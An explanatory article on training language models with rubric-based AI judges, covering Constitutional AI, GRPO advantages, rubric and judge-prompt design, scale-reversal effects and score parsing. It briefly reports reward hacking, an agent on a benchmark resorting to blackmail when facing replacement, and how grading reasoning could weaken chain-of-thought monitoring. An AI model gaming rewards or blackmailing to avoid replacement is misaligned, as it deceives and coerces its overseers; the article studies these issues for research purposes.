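# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback with rubric-based judges: how scores become rewards, and how far they depend on the judge model

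## Training a model on another model's judgments

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using assessments of its outputs by a second language model rather than a person. The model being trained is called the policy, and the second model is called the judge. The policy writes a response to a prompt, and the response receives a numerical reward based on the judge's assessment. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. Developers use a judge mainly for tasks where no program can check the answer. In those tasks, the judge's grades may be the only information about quality that the policy receives.

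Some tasks need no judge. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines a task as verifiable when an objective ground truth settles whether the output is correct. For example, a few lines of code can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, or run a program against its tests. Where the criteria are subjective, as with creative writing, the reward has to come from human feedback, a model of human preferences or a language model's annotations. Medical and scientific questions fall somewhere between, because they involve facts but an accurate answer can still leave out a warning. A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a response, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the checkable case as the smallest possible rubric, with one criterion and a program that returns 0 or 1.

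Open-ended requests are common. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), contractors sorted prompts that users had submitted to OpenAI's API. About 72% were text generation, brainstorming, chat or rewriting, and 8% were classification, extraction or questions about a supplied text. The sample is old and comes from one company's customers, so the exact shares may not hold today.

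### From human labels to AI labels

RLAIF uses most of the same method as the earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on example answers written by 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the fine-tuned model, called the policy, to raise that number. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

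A formula has to connect rankings with numbers, and a common choice is the Bradley–Terry model. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the reward. Only the difference between the two rewards counts. If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. RLHF usually adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model (the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the distance), which keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

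*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gave RLAIF its name and described the first such system, in which a model supplied the harmlessness labels and humans supplied the helpfulness labels. The Anthropic team wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness and called such a list a constitution. In the first stage, a model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour, criticised its own answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a separate feedback model, given one of the principles, chose the less harmful one. The team trained a reward model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning against that reward model to produce the final policy.

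Bai and colleagues wanted to cut costs and make the training goals easier to understand. They argued that anyone can read a list of principles, while tens of thousands of human labels are impossible to summarise. Crowdworkers found the new models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained with human feedback. That comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the test instructions told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. When training ran too long, the policy became harsh or padded its answers with phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This was an early case of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the quality it stands for does not.

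Earlier work had not settled whether AI labels could fully replace human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, tested this on three tasks. The researchers trained policies from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in its family, using either a reward model built on human preferences or one built on the preferences of the much larger PaLM 2 L. Human evaluators compared the results with each other and with a baseline that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

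| Human evaluation | RLAIF | RLHF | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | 63% | 64% | – |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

The small gaps in the first two rows are not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy about as often as the RLHF policy, choosing it 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

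The draw came with a strong judge, PaLM 2 L, which agreed with the human label on summaries in 78.0% of cases, about as often as human annotators agree with each other (73–77%). The mid-sized PaLM 2 S reached 73.8%, and PaLM 2 XS only 62.7%. The weaker labels affected the trained policy less than these figures suggest. When PaLM 2 XS supplied the labels, evaluators preferred the trained policy to the baseline 68% of the time, against 71% with PaLM 2 L, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A judge that is wrong fairly often can apparently still improve the policy, at least on a task like summarising Reddit posts. This 2023 comparison within one model family cannot show how far that holds for longer and more specialised work.

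The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response to another with the probability that a model does. Evaluating this substitution requires measuring how closely the model's probability matches the person's, and how the difference affects the trained policy.

### Three uses of a judge

In what Lee and colleagues call canonical RLAIF, the judge labels pairs of responses before reinforcement learning begins, and a separate reward model learns from the labels. The judge is not used after that, and because it labels each pair only once, even a very large judge is practical. However, the reward model becomes outdated, because it learned from the initial policy's outputs and the policy's new outputs resemble them less and less as training continues. Developers can collect new labels and retrain the reward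 model, but this takes time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pair labels but needs no reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward in the usual RLHF objective can be rewritten in terms of the policy itself. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the starting model's. The extra term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, leaving an ordinary classification loss on a fixed set of pairs. Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the greatest weight on pairs that the policy currently puts in the wrong order, and requires no sampling of new responses. Rafailov and colleagues worked with human preferences, but the same loss can be used with labels from any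 source. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists a method called RLCF that grades responses against a checklist written for each prompt and trains with DPO.

The judge can also score every response directly during training. Lee and colleagues tried this and called it direct-RLAIF. PaLM 2 XS rated each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, then rescaled. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model based on the same judge's judgments. In the dialogue experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time.

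Judges that reason at length before grading require a lot of compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used four machines with eight graphics processors each to train the policy and another four machines to run such judges. To save compute, they mainly used pointwise judging, which grades each response alone, rather than pairwise judging, which picks the better of two. With eight responses to a prompt, pointwise judging takes eight calls, while comparing every pair would take 28.

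Developers have also moved towards finer grades. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback started with pairwise preferences and later grew to include rubric-based rewards for domains without verifiable answers. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored rubric items and used 89 of them in their experiments. The model to be fine-tuned scored candidate responses on each item, and a weighted sum of the scores served as the reward. They then fine-tuned the model on the best-scoring candidate for each prompt, without using a reinforcement learning algorithm. This approach lets a developer adjust the weight of a single behaviour, whereas in 2022 a feedback model applied one broad principle at a time to a pair of responses.

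### Scores within a group

A score of 0.6 may be poor on an easy prompt and excellent on a hard one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by comparing responses to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of responses, and each receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

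advantage of response i = (reward of i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Every token in the response (roughly a word or piece of a word) gets this advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in responses that scored above the mean and lowers it for tokens in responses that scored below. Clipping limits how far any probability can move in one step. PPO, the older algorithm, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. *OR Else* (2026) points out that using the group mean makes the critic unnecessary.

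GRPO has spread quickly in this field. Of the 19 methods that Shan and Shao tabulate, nine train with GRPO or an extension of it, and three with DPO or an extension of it. Group sizes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, Gunjal and colleagues used 16, and Liu and colleagues used eight.

Suppose the prompt asks how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day, and the judge gives four responses, A to D, the rewards 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. D is well written but states a dangerous dose. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.255. The two columns on the right repeat the calculation for a judge that misses D's error and gives it 0.9.

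| Response | Reward | Advantage | Reward, error overlooked | Advantage, error overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +1.18 | 0.8 | +0.63 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.39 | 0.6 | −0.63 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.26 |
| D | 0.1 | −1.57 | 0.9 | +1.26 |

With correct grades, training reinforces A most strongly and discourages D. C's grade equals the mean, so its advantage is zero. With the one mistaken grade, training reinforces D most strongly instead. The mistake also raises the mean to 0.7, which changes the advantage of every response in the group. B's advantage is now negative because its grade, though unchanged, is below the new mean.

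If the judge marks all four responses down by 0.1, or halves every score, the advantages don't change, because the advantages in GRPO depend only on the order and relative spacing of rewards within a group. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the grades. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case. The size of the advantages also depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. The figures above divide the sum of squared deviations by four. Dividing by three, as statisticians do when they estimate from a sample, would shrink A's advantage from 1.18 to 1.02 without changing the order.

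The formula has no term for uncertainty in the grades. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that the training methods it reviews treat the reward signal as fully reliable. It also reports that about 20% of the annotations are wrong even in PRM800K, a mathematical reasoning dataset carefully labelled by trained annotators.

### From rubric to update

The medical experiments of Gunjal and colleagues show each step from a written rubric to an updated model. A strong language model first wrote a rubric for each question, with 7 to 20 criteria and a grade of importance for each. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, then received a prompt containing the question, one response and the criteria. Software extracted from the judge's written reply either a yes or no on each criterion or one rating from 1 to 10 for the whole response, and converted the result into a single reward on a common scale. The training algorithm,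 GRPO, compared the 16 rewards for each question and updated the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

The training algorithm receives only the reward, so it cannot distinguish between different causes of the same wrong reward. The cause could be a vague criterion, a judge's reply that the software parses incorrectly, or a gap in the judge model's knowledge, such as the correct dose of a drug.

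## Rubrics and judge prompts

A judge can grade only from its own knowledge and the text in its prompt. That text nearly always includes the task, the policy's response and instructions on how the judge should reply. Most prompts also include grading criteria, and some include a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model, or scale anchors, which describe what particular scores mean. Developers handle each of these differently, and their choices affect both the grades and the trained policy.

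### What the judge receives

The simplest prompt has no criteria. For a baseline, Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge a question and a response and asked it to rate overall quality from 1, "very poor", to 10, "excellent". The judge had to start its reply with the rating as a whole number in JSON, a format that software can read easily. A second baseline added a reference answer, and the judge rated how well the response compared with it. Their rubric prompt listed criteria instead, and the judge gave one rating for how well the response satisfied them all together.

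Other prompts cover one criterion at a time. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of judge protocols, uses such a prompt as its standard setting. The prompt contains the conversation and one rubric item, and the judge writes an explanation followed by "true" or "false". Much of the prompt deals with likely misreadings. A response must satisfy every part of an item that has several, but it need not mention every example listed after "such as". Some items describe faults, such as "Is overly verbose", and for these the judge must answer "true" when the fault is present, even though that counts against the response.

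In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on ethical dilemmas and used the same model as the judge, with two prompts. The first contains the task, the response and one criterion written for that task. The judge must ignore every other quality of the response and grade the text as written, without guessing what the policy meant. It also receives a warning that the task may bait the assistant into a bad action, and that a well-argued rationale cannot make up for failing to meet the criterion. The judge writes one to four sentences of reasoning and ends with a JSON verdict. The second prompt replaces the criterion with one section of a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. The judge first decides whether the section is relevant to the exchange and, if it is, whether the response adheres to it.

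Prompts that ask for a number usually need anchors, which define what the scores mean. In the 0-to-10 prompt of Zhang, Li and colleagues, 0 means no match with the criterion, 10 means full satisfaction, and the scores in between mean partial satisfaction. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) told their judges to give the top score only when it was hard to find any flaw. This instruction helps keep good responses from all getting the same score.

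| Prompt | What the judge receives besides the task and response | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rating (Gunjal and colleagues) | Nothing | One rating, 1 to 10 |
| Reference rating (Gunjal and colleagues) | A reference answer | One rating, 1 to 10 |
| Rubric rating (Gunjal and colleagues) | All criteria, with importance labels | One rating, 1 to 10 |
| Single criterion (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | One criterion | An explanation, then true or false |
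| Batched criteria (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | All criteria, numbered | An explanation and true or false for each |
| Model spec section (*SIGMA*) | One section of general principles | Whether it applies, and whether the response adheres |

Each of these prompts also specifies a reply format so that software can extract the verdict, though judges sometimes don't follow the format.

### What the judge does not receive

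Many models write a chain of thought before their final response, so developers must decide whether to show it to the judge. In *SIGMA*, the judge receives only the task and the final response. If the chain of thought were graded too, training would push the policy towards reasoning that scores well, and that reasoning could become a poorer guide to how the policy reached its answer. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues suggest that grading only the response may keep the chain of thought more useful for monitoring.

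They did not test this suggestion, and withholding the chain of thought removes only the direct pressure on it. GRPO normally applies a response's advantage to the reasoning that came before it, so training still reinforces reasoning that tends to lead to high grades. The tasks in *SIGMA* also ask the policy to explain what it would do and why, so the judge grades a stated rationale even though it never reads the chain of thought.

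Judges that work on one criterion at a time do not receive the other criteria or the earlier verdicts, so a good result on one item cannot influence the next. The single-criterion prompts above also omit the item's weight, and the software combines the verdicts afterwards. In pointwise judging, the judge also has no other response to compare against, so it may give two responses the same grade even when one explains a point slightly better.

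The policy does not receive the rubric. If it did, it could learn to copy the criteria into its response, which would raise the grade without showing any ability to work out what a good answer needs.

### General principles and prompt-specific rubrics

A general principle such as "be accurate" applies to any prompt, but the judge must work out what it requires in each case. The 16 principles of Bai and colleagues are an early example of general principles.

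Gunjal and colleagues tested a generic rubric that applied the same four criteria to every prompt: the response is correct, answers the whole question, is concise and meets the user's practical needs. Policies trained with it did worse than those trained with rubrics written for each prompt. One of their medical questions, about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours, shows why. To apply the generic criterion on correctness, the judge must already have the answer. The prompt-specific rubric requires a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents, which even a small model can check. Such a rubric supplies knowledge that the judge may lack, but any error or important omission in the rubric affects every grade based on it.

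Two prompts can also look nearly identical and call for opposite behaviour. *SIGMA* builds its training tasks in such pairs. In one pair, a research assistant system receives a request to combine old and new ecological data. In the first version, the project lead allows the system to keep the old data for future queries, and the rubric requires the system to plan to keep it. In the second, the lead approves only a single analysis, and the rubric requires the system not to keep the data. The principle of staying within one's authority covers both cases, and each rubric specifies for the judge what that principle means in its case.

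Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues compared the two kinds of criteria by training with rubric grades alone, with grades on the general principles alone, and with the product of the two. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to models that can use tools, a model scores higher if it carries out more of the harmful task. The starting model scored 22.6. Training on the general principles alone raised the score to 26.7, while the rubrics alone lowered it to 16.1 and the combination lowered it to 14.9. The rubrics alone did little on Agentic Misalignment, a benchmark in which an email agent facing replacement can resort to blackmail or other unethical acts, but the combination cut the rate of such acts from 79.1% to 9.0%. This suggests that training on specific criteria improves behavior in the cases they cover and that broad principles help in situations that no rubric writer described, although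 the evidence comes from one model that served as its own judge.

The quality of the rubrics also mattered. Before using a task, the *SIGMA* team checked that a sample good response passed every criterion and that sample bad responses failed the intended ones. They also discarded tasks that the model already passed easily. When they trained on first drafts without this checking and revision, the Agentic Misalignment rate was 20.3% instead of 9.0%.

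Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined specific and general judgments in another way. GPT-5 wrote a weighted rubric from each prompt before training began, without a reference answer, so every response to a prompt was judged by the same criteria. A judge marked each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", and in a separate call scored the whole response from 0 to 10 without using the rubric. Small programs checked requirements that code can verify, such as word limits and forbidden phrases.

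Weng and colleagues tested the combined method on RewardBench v2, a benchmark that tests whether a judge or reward model prefers the better response. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 66.3 by itself and 78.1 with the combined method. The largest gain, from 34.4 to 53.8, came on precise instructions, where the programs could help most. A stronger judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gained less, from 80.0 to 85.1. Training with the combined reward raised four policies' average scores across five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points.

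### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with plain ratings. They built two training sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one medical and one scientific. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, with a reference answer as a guide. The instructions asked for at least seven items per rubric, and the average was 7.5. Each item has a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight, and a grader should be able to apply it without outside knowledge.

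Each item also has one of four labels. "Essential" items are facts or safety checks without which a response is invalid, "important" items cover key reasoning and completeness, "optional" items are useful extras, and "pitfall" items describe common mistakes. In the medical set, 31% of items are essential, 34% important, 22% optional and 13% pitfalls.

Training on a single rating, for which the judge balances the criteria itself, produced stronger policies overall than training on a weighted average of separate yes/no verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues found the fixed weights in that average harder to tune, but these weights make it easier to see why a response received its grade.

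The main comparison is between a policy trained on the single rubric rating and one trained on the plain rating without a rubric. The rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative, so the second gain is less than seven percentage points. GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the HealthBench grader, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from the policy learning what that judge rewards. The GPQA-Diamond gain is harder to explain this way because the test has an answer key.

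A further experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
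| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric generated with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding a reference answer to the plain rating raised the score by 7.8 points, a rubric without a reference raised it by 8.1, and both together raised it by 12.0. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the judge better information, and a reference answer alone provides a good part of it. The weakest rubric method beat the reference rating by only 0.3 points in this table, though Gunjal and colleagues call the difference significant and give no error margins for it. The generated rubrics did about as well as the human ones, at least when the generating model had a good answer to work from.

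The number of criteria seemed to matter more than their labels. In other HealthBench runs, rubrics cut down to essential items gave a score of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for full rubrics. Removing the importance labels from the full rubrics raised the score to 38.8%. Removing the pitfall items left it at 37.2%, and the team suggests this is because it is hard for a model to predict the mistakes a policy will actually make.

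The wording of the pitfall items may be another reason. Gunjal and colleagues say they word these items positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that a response earns credit by satisfying them. However, they tell the rubric-writing model to begin these items with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and give them a negative weight. The pitfall item in the bicarbonate rubric describes a response that fails to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection. Their formula gives pitfalls a positive weight of 0.9, so if this item went into it unchanged, a judge that read the item literally would reward a response for leaving out the warning.

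Every judge tested also picked the better of two answers more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges gained most. Each pair contained one of 3,027 clinician-approved answers and a worse version of it, which a model produced by, for example, removing a safety warning or adding a subtle error. The benefit in training was less consistent. Rubrics raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with the 14-billion version.

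### Ratings, critiques and batching

Gunjal and colleagues changed several things at once when they moved from separate yes/no checks to a single rating, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed and changed one feature of the judge call at a time. Their standard setting uses one call per criterion, with a written critique followed by a true-or-false verdict. They also tried a rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion, a verdict before the critique or without one, and a single call covering all the criteria.

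They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The judge was either the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B. They trained on the medical and scientific prompts from Gunjal and colleagues and tested the policies on four test sets, with the larger GPT-OSS-120B as grader. Two policies, two judges and four test sets make 16 comparisons for each change.

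| Change to the judge call | Best with Qwen2.5-3B | Best with GPT-OSS-20B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 10 of 16 |
| Verdict first, then critique | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 16 |

The second row compares three options and includes two ties for first place. Results differed widely between the judges, which the totals don't show. Ratings helped with GPT-OSS-20B, but with the smaller judge they lost more often than they won. Putting the verdict first was best every time with the smaller judge and only half the time with the larger one. Many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. For example, one policy scored 0.400 with ratings and 0.371 with true-or-false answers, but the standard deviation across runs with ratings was 0.071.

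To explain the advantage of ratings, Zhang, Li and colleagues looked at the tie rate, which is the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that receive equal rewards. In their example, six of eight responses receive a reward of 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0. The six equal rewards account for 15 of the 28 pairs, so the tie rate is 53.6%.

The mean reward in this group is 0.675, and the GRPO formula gives each of the six top responses an advantage of about +0.47, the seventh −0.28 and the last −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the last response, but it gets no information about which of the top six is best.

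True-or-false verdicts produce ties because they allow few totals. With three equally weighted criteria, they allow only four, while ratings from 0 to 10 allow 31. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. In seven of the eight, they also reduced the share of groups in which every response got the same score.

However, ties cannot be the full explanation. With the smaller judge, putting the verdict before the critique raised the tie rate in all four combinations of policy and subject, yet the trained policies scored higher on every test. When GPT-OSS-20B gave medical verdicts with no critique, the tie rate was 69.4%, compared with 34.8% in the standard setting, but the resulting policy scored 0.262 on HealthBench, against 0.261 for the standard setting. The tie figures come from the first 80 training steps of a single run and may not reflect later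 stages, but they suggest that a policy can learn well from a reward with many ties.

The result on critiques is unexpected, because writing out reasoning before an answer often helps language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then give a verdict to match it, which cannot happen if the verdict comes first. This would also explain why the order mattered less with the more capable judge. In a smaller test with a seven-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size, giving the verdict first worked better than giving the critique first on three of four test sets.

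Putting all the criteria in one call greatly reduces the number of calls. With an average of 7.5 criteria, a group of eight responses needs about 60 separate calls but only eight batched ones. How much quality suffers depends on the judge. When Qwen2.5-3B received all the criteria together, it output "true" more often at every position in the list, with the largest increases near the beginning and middle. On the science prompts, its tie rate rose from 32.5% to 57.0% for one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Batching usually lowered the trained policy's score, though often by less than 0.01. With the seven-billion-parameter policy, each method gave the higher score on two test sets.

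### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

The same study suggests that choosing the judge prompt with the most accurate verdicts can be a mistake. To measure accuracy, Zhang, Li and colleagues collected responses from training and had three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, grade them. The researchers treated the majority verdict, or the average for ratings, as the correct answer.

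By this measure, GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with true or false in all four combinations of policy and subject, but its ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Qwen2.5-3B was more accurate with ratings in three of the four combinations, but its ratings produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. A developer who chose between the two formats on accuracy would usually have picked the one that produced the worse policy.

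One reason may be that training depends on how the judge scores responses relative to each other, which accuracy doesn't directly measure. A judge that marks every response too low by the same amount is less accurate, but the GRPO advantages stay the same. A judge can also be right about most criteria and still fail to separate the best response from the second best.

The study also measured how stable the judges were. To measure repeated-call agreement, the researchers ran each judgment five times with the same settings and averaged the agreement over the ten pairs of runs. To measure decision-rule robustness, they told the judges to be stricter or more lenient about indirect evidence and checked whether the verdict stayed the same. Ratings did better on both measures in seven of eight combinations, which could help explain why training on them worked well.

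Ratings look more stable than true/false answers partly because the study gives partial credit for ratings that are close. If a judge rates a borderline item 6 in one run and 7 in another, the agreement is 0.9, but if it answers true in one and false in the other, the agreement is 0. The accuracy figures have a similar problem, since a rating of 7 loses credit against a panel average of 10 even where both would count as "true". The mismatch between accuracy and training benefit is still a good reason to test a judge prompt by training with it, but the accuracy differences mean less than their size suggests.

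### Reversing the scale

Another weakness of ratings is that they can depend on the direction of the scale. A judge that follows the rubric's definitions should give equivalent scores whether 5 means excellent and 1 means very poor, or the reverse. Kim and colleagues tested this with seven judges on five benchmarks, using the same prompts with the scale in each direction. They converted the reversed scores back, so a 1 on a five-point scale became a 5, and counted how often the two scores matched exactly.

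A judge's scores also vary between runs of the same prompt, so the researchers ran the normal prompt twice and used the agreement between those runs as a baseline. They measured the effect of reversal as the drop in agreement below that baseline. The table gives the results for four of the judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with human ratings.

| Judge | Same scale twice | Normal and reversed scale | Drop |
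|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points |

Agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than two points in 30 of them. Larger models were not reliably better. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 dropped more than the 27-billion version on four of five benchmarks. Gemma-4-31B was the most consistent judge, almost always repeating its own score, but it was also among the most sensitive to the scale's direction. On one benchmark with a ten-point scale, its agreement fell from 95.6% to 62.3% when the scale was reversed. GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used for their ratings from 1 to 10, fell from 77.2% to 50.0% on the same benchmark.

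The effect seems to depend on the type of criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges were least affected when checking a summary's facts against the source text and most affected when rating coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check a criterion against something outside the response. They treat this as a hypothesis because safety criteria, though fairly explicit, were among the most affected on another benchmark.

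A simple remedy is to score each response on both the normal and the reversed scale and average the results. This improved accuracy over a single normal pass in 17 of 21 cases on the three benchmarks that compare pairs of responses. But it doubles the number of judge calls, and averaging any two passes can by itself reduce noise. The mixed average did not clearly beat both two normal passes and two reversed passes in any of 20 settings. For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, it was 2.8 points better than two normal passes but only 0.2 points better than two reversed ones, well within the margin of error. Most of the gain there may have come from the reversed scale, which seemed to work better for this judge.

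Kim and colleagues did not train any policies, so the effect on training is uncertain. With GRPO, reversal would matter only where it changed the order or relative spacing of the responses' scores, and exact agreement does not measure how often that happens. On one benchmark, reversal changed the top-ranked system for two of the seven judges, which is some evidence that order can change.

Negative criteria may create the same difficulty in an ordinary rubric. In the 0-to-10 prompt of Zhang, Li and colleagues, the judge scores each item as written, including items that describe undesirable behaviour, so a 10 can mean an excellent result or a serious fault depending on the item. Neither study tested whether judges make more errors on such items, but rubric writers can avoid the problem by phrasing every criterion so that a high score is good.

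## Reading a score out of the judge's reply

A judge returns text, but the training algorithm needs a numerical reward. A parser, usually a short piece of code, searches the reply for a verdict and converts it to a number. If the judge ends with "Score: 7", the parser must find the 7 and check that it lies on the scale. Sometimes the parser finds no verdict, which is called a parse failure. It can also return a verdict that the judge did not give, which is harder to notice because the program keeps running normally.

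### Strict parsing and enforced formats

A strict parser accepts only one format. If the prompt asks for a JSON object with a "score" field holding a whole number from 1 to 10, the parser rejects everything else, even a valid object with a sentence in front of it. Strict parsers rarely misread a verdict, but they discard replies that a person would understand.

Schema-enforced output prevents most of these mismatches. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the permitted reply, and the serving software blocks any token that would violate it. If the schema allows only "A", "B" or "tie", the judge can produce nothing else. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, used this method when measuring how often a judge's verdict changes between identical calls. The Gemini judges received a schema with two fields, an explanation and a verdict, and the Claude judges had to call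 a tool that took the same fields as input. At least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every combination of judge and benchmark.

The order of the fields determines whether the judge writes its critique before or after the verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that this order can affect the trained policy. Ayyagari put the explanation first, so the judge could still reason before choosing.

A schema controls only the form of the reply. A judge with no basis for choosing must still give a verdict unless the schema includes an option such as "cannot tell". The reply can also be cut off at its length limit before it reaches the verdict field. Ayyagari notes earlier evidence that format restrictions can change how models perform on reasoning tasks, so a judge may grade somewhat differently with a schema than without one.

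### Tolerant parsing

Tolerant parsing accepts replies that depart from the requested format, using a series of fallback rules. Suppose the prompt asks for a JSON object with a "score" field, and the judge writes "Here is my assessment", followed by a code block containing {"Rating": "8/10"}. A tolerant parser might handle it like this:

1. Remove the code fences, the lines of backticks that mark the start and end of a code block.
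2. Find the first complete JSON object and ignore the text around it.
3. Treat "Rating", "rating" and "grade" as other names for "score".
4. Convert "8/10" to the number 8.
5. Clip a number outside the scale to the nearest end of it, so that 11 becomes 10.
6. If there is no usable object, search the text for a pattern such as "score: 8".

Each step recovers scores from some replies but can misread others. The first JSON object in a reply may be an example that the judge copied from its instructions, with the real verdict further down. Clipping is reasonable for an 11 on a ten-point scale, but a judge that writes 35 may be using a scale from 0 to 100, and clipping then turns a poor grade into a perfect one. A true-or-false field can be misread if its value arrives as text, because Python converts any non-empty text, even "false", to true.

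Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, describe a full set of fallback rules. They tested 16 small judge models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on whether they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones when given the reference answer. One setting allowed the judge ten tokens, enough for a one-word verdict. The other allowed 8,192 tokens for reasoning and asked for the verdict in a LaTeX box, a command that mathematicians use to frame a final answer. The same parser handled both settings by trying six rules in order:

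```
rules, most reliable first:
    1. a boxed verdict
    2. a verdict in bold type
    3. a labelled verdict, such as "verdict: correct"
    4. a reply, first line or first word that is or starts with a verdict
    5. a sentence such as "the solution is correct"
    6. any "correct" or "incorrect" in the text

for each rule, in order:
    find every match in the reply
    if there is at least one match:
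        return the last match
return UNDEFINED
```

The parser takes the last match because a judge's reply may mention one verdict before giving a different final one. The first rule handled most replies under the long limit, while the last three handled most of them under the short limit.

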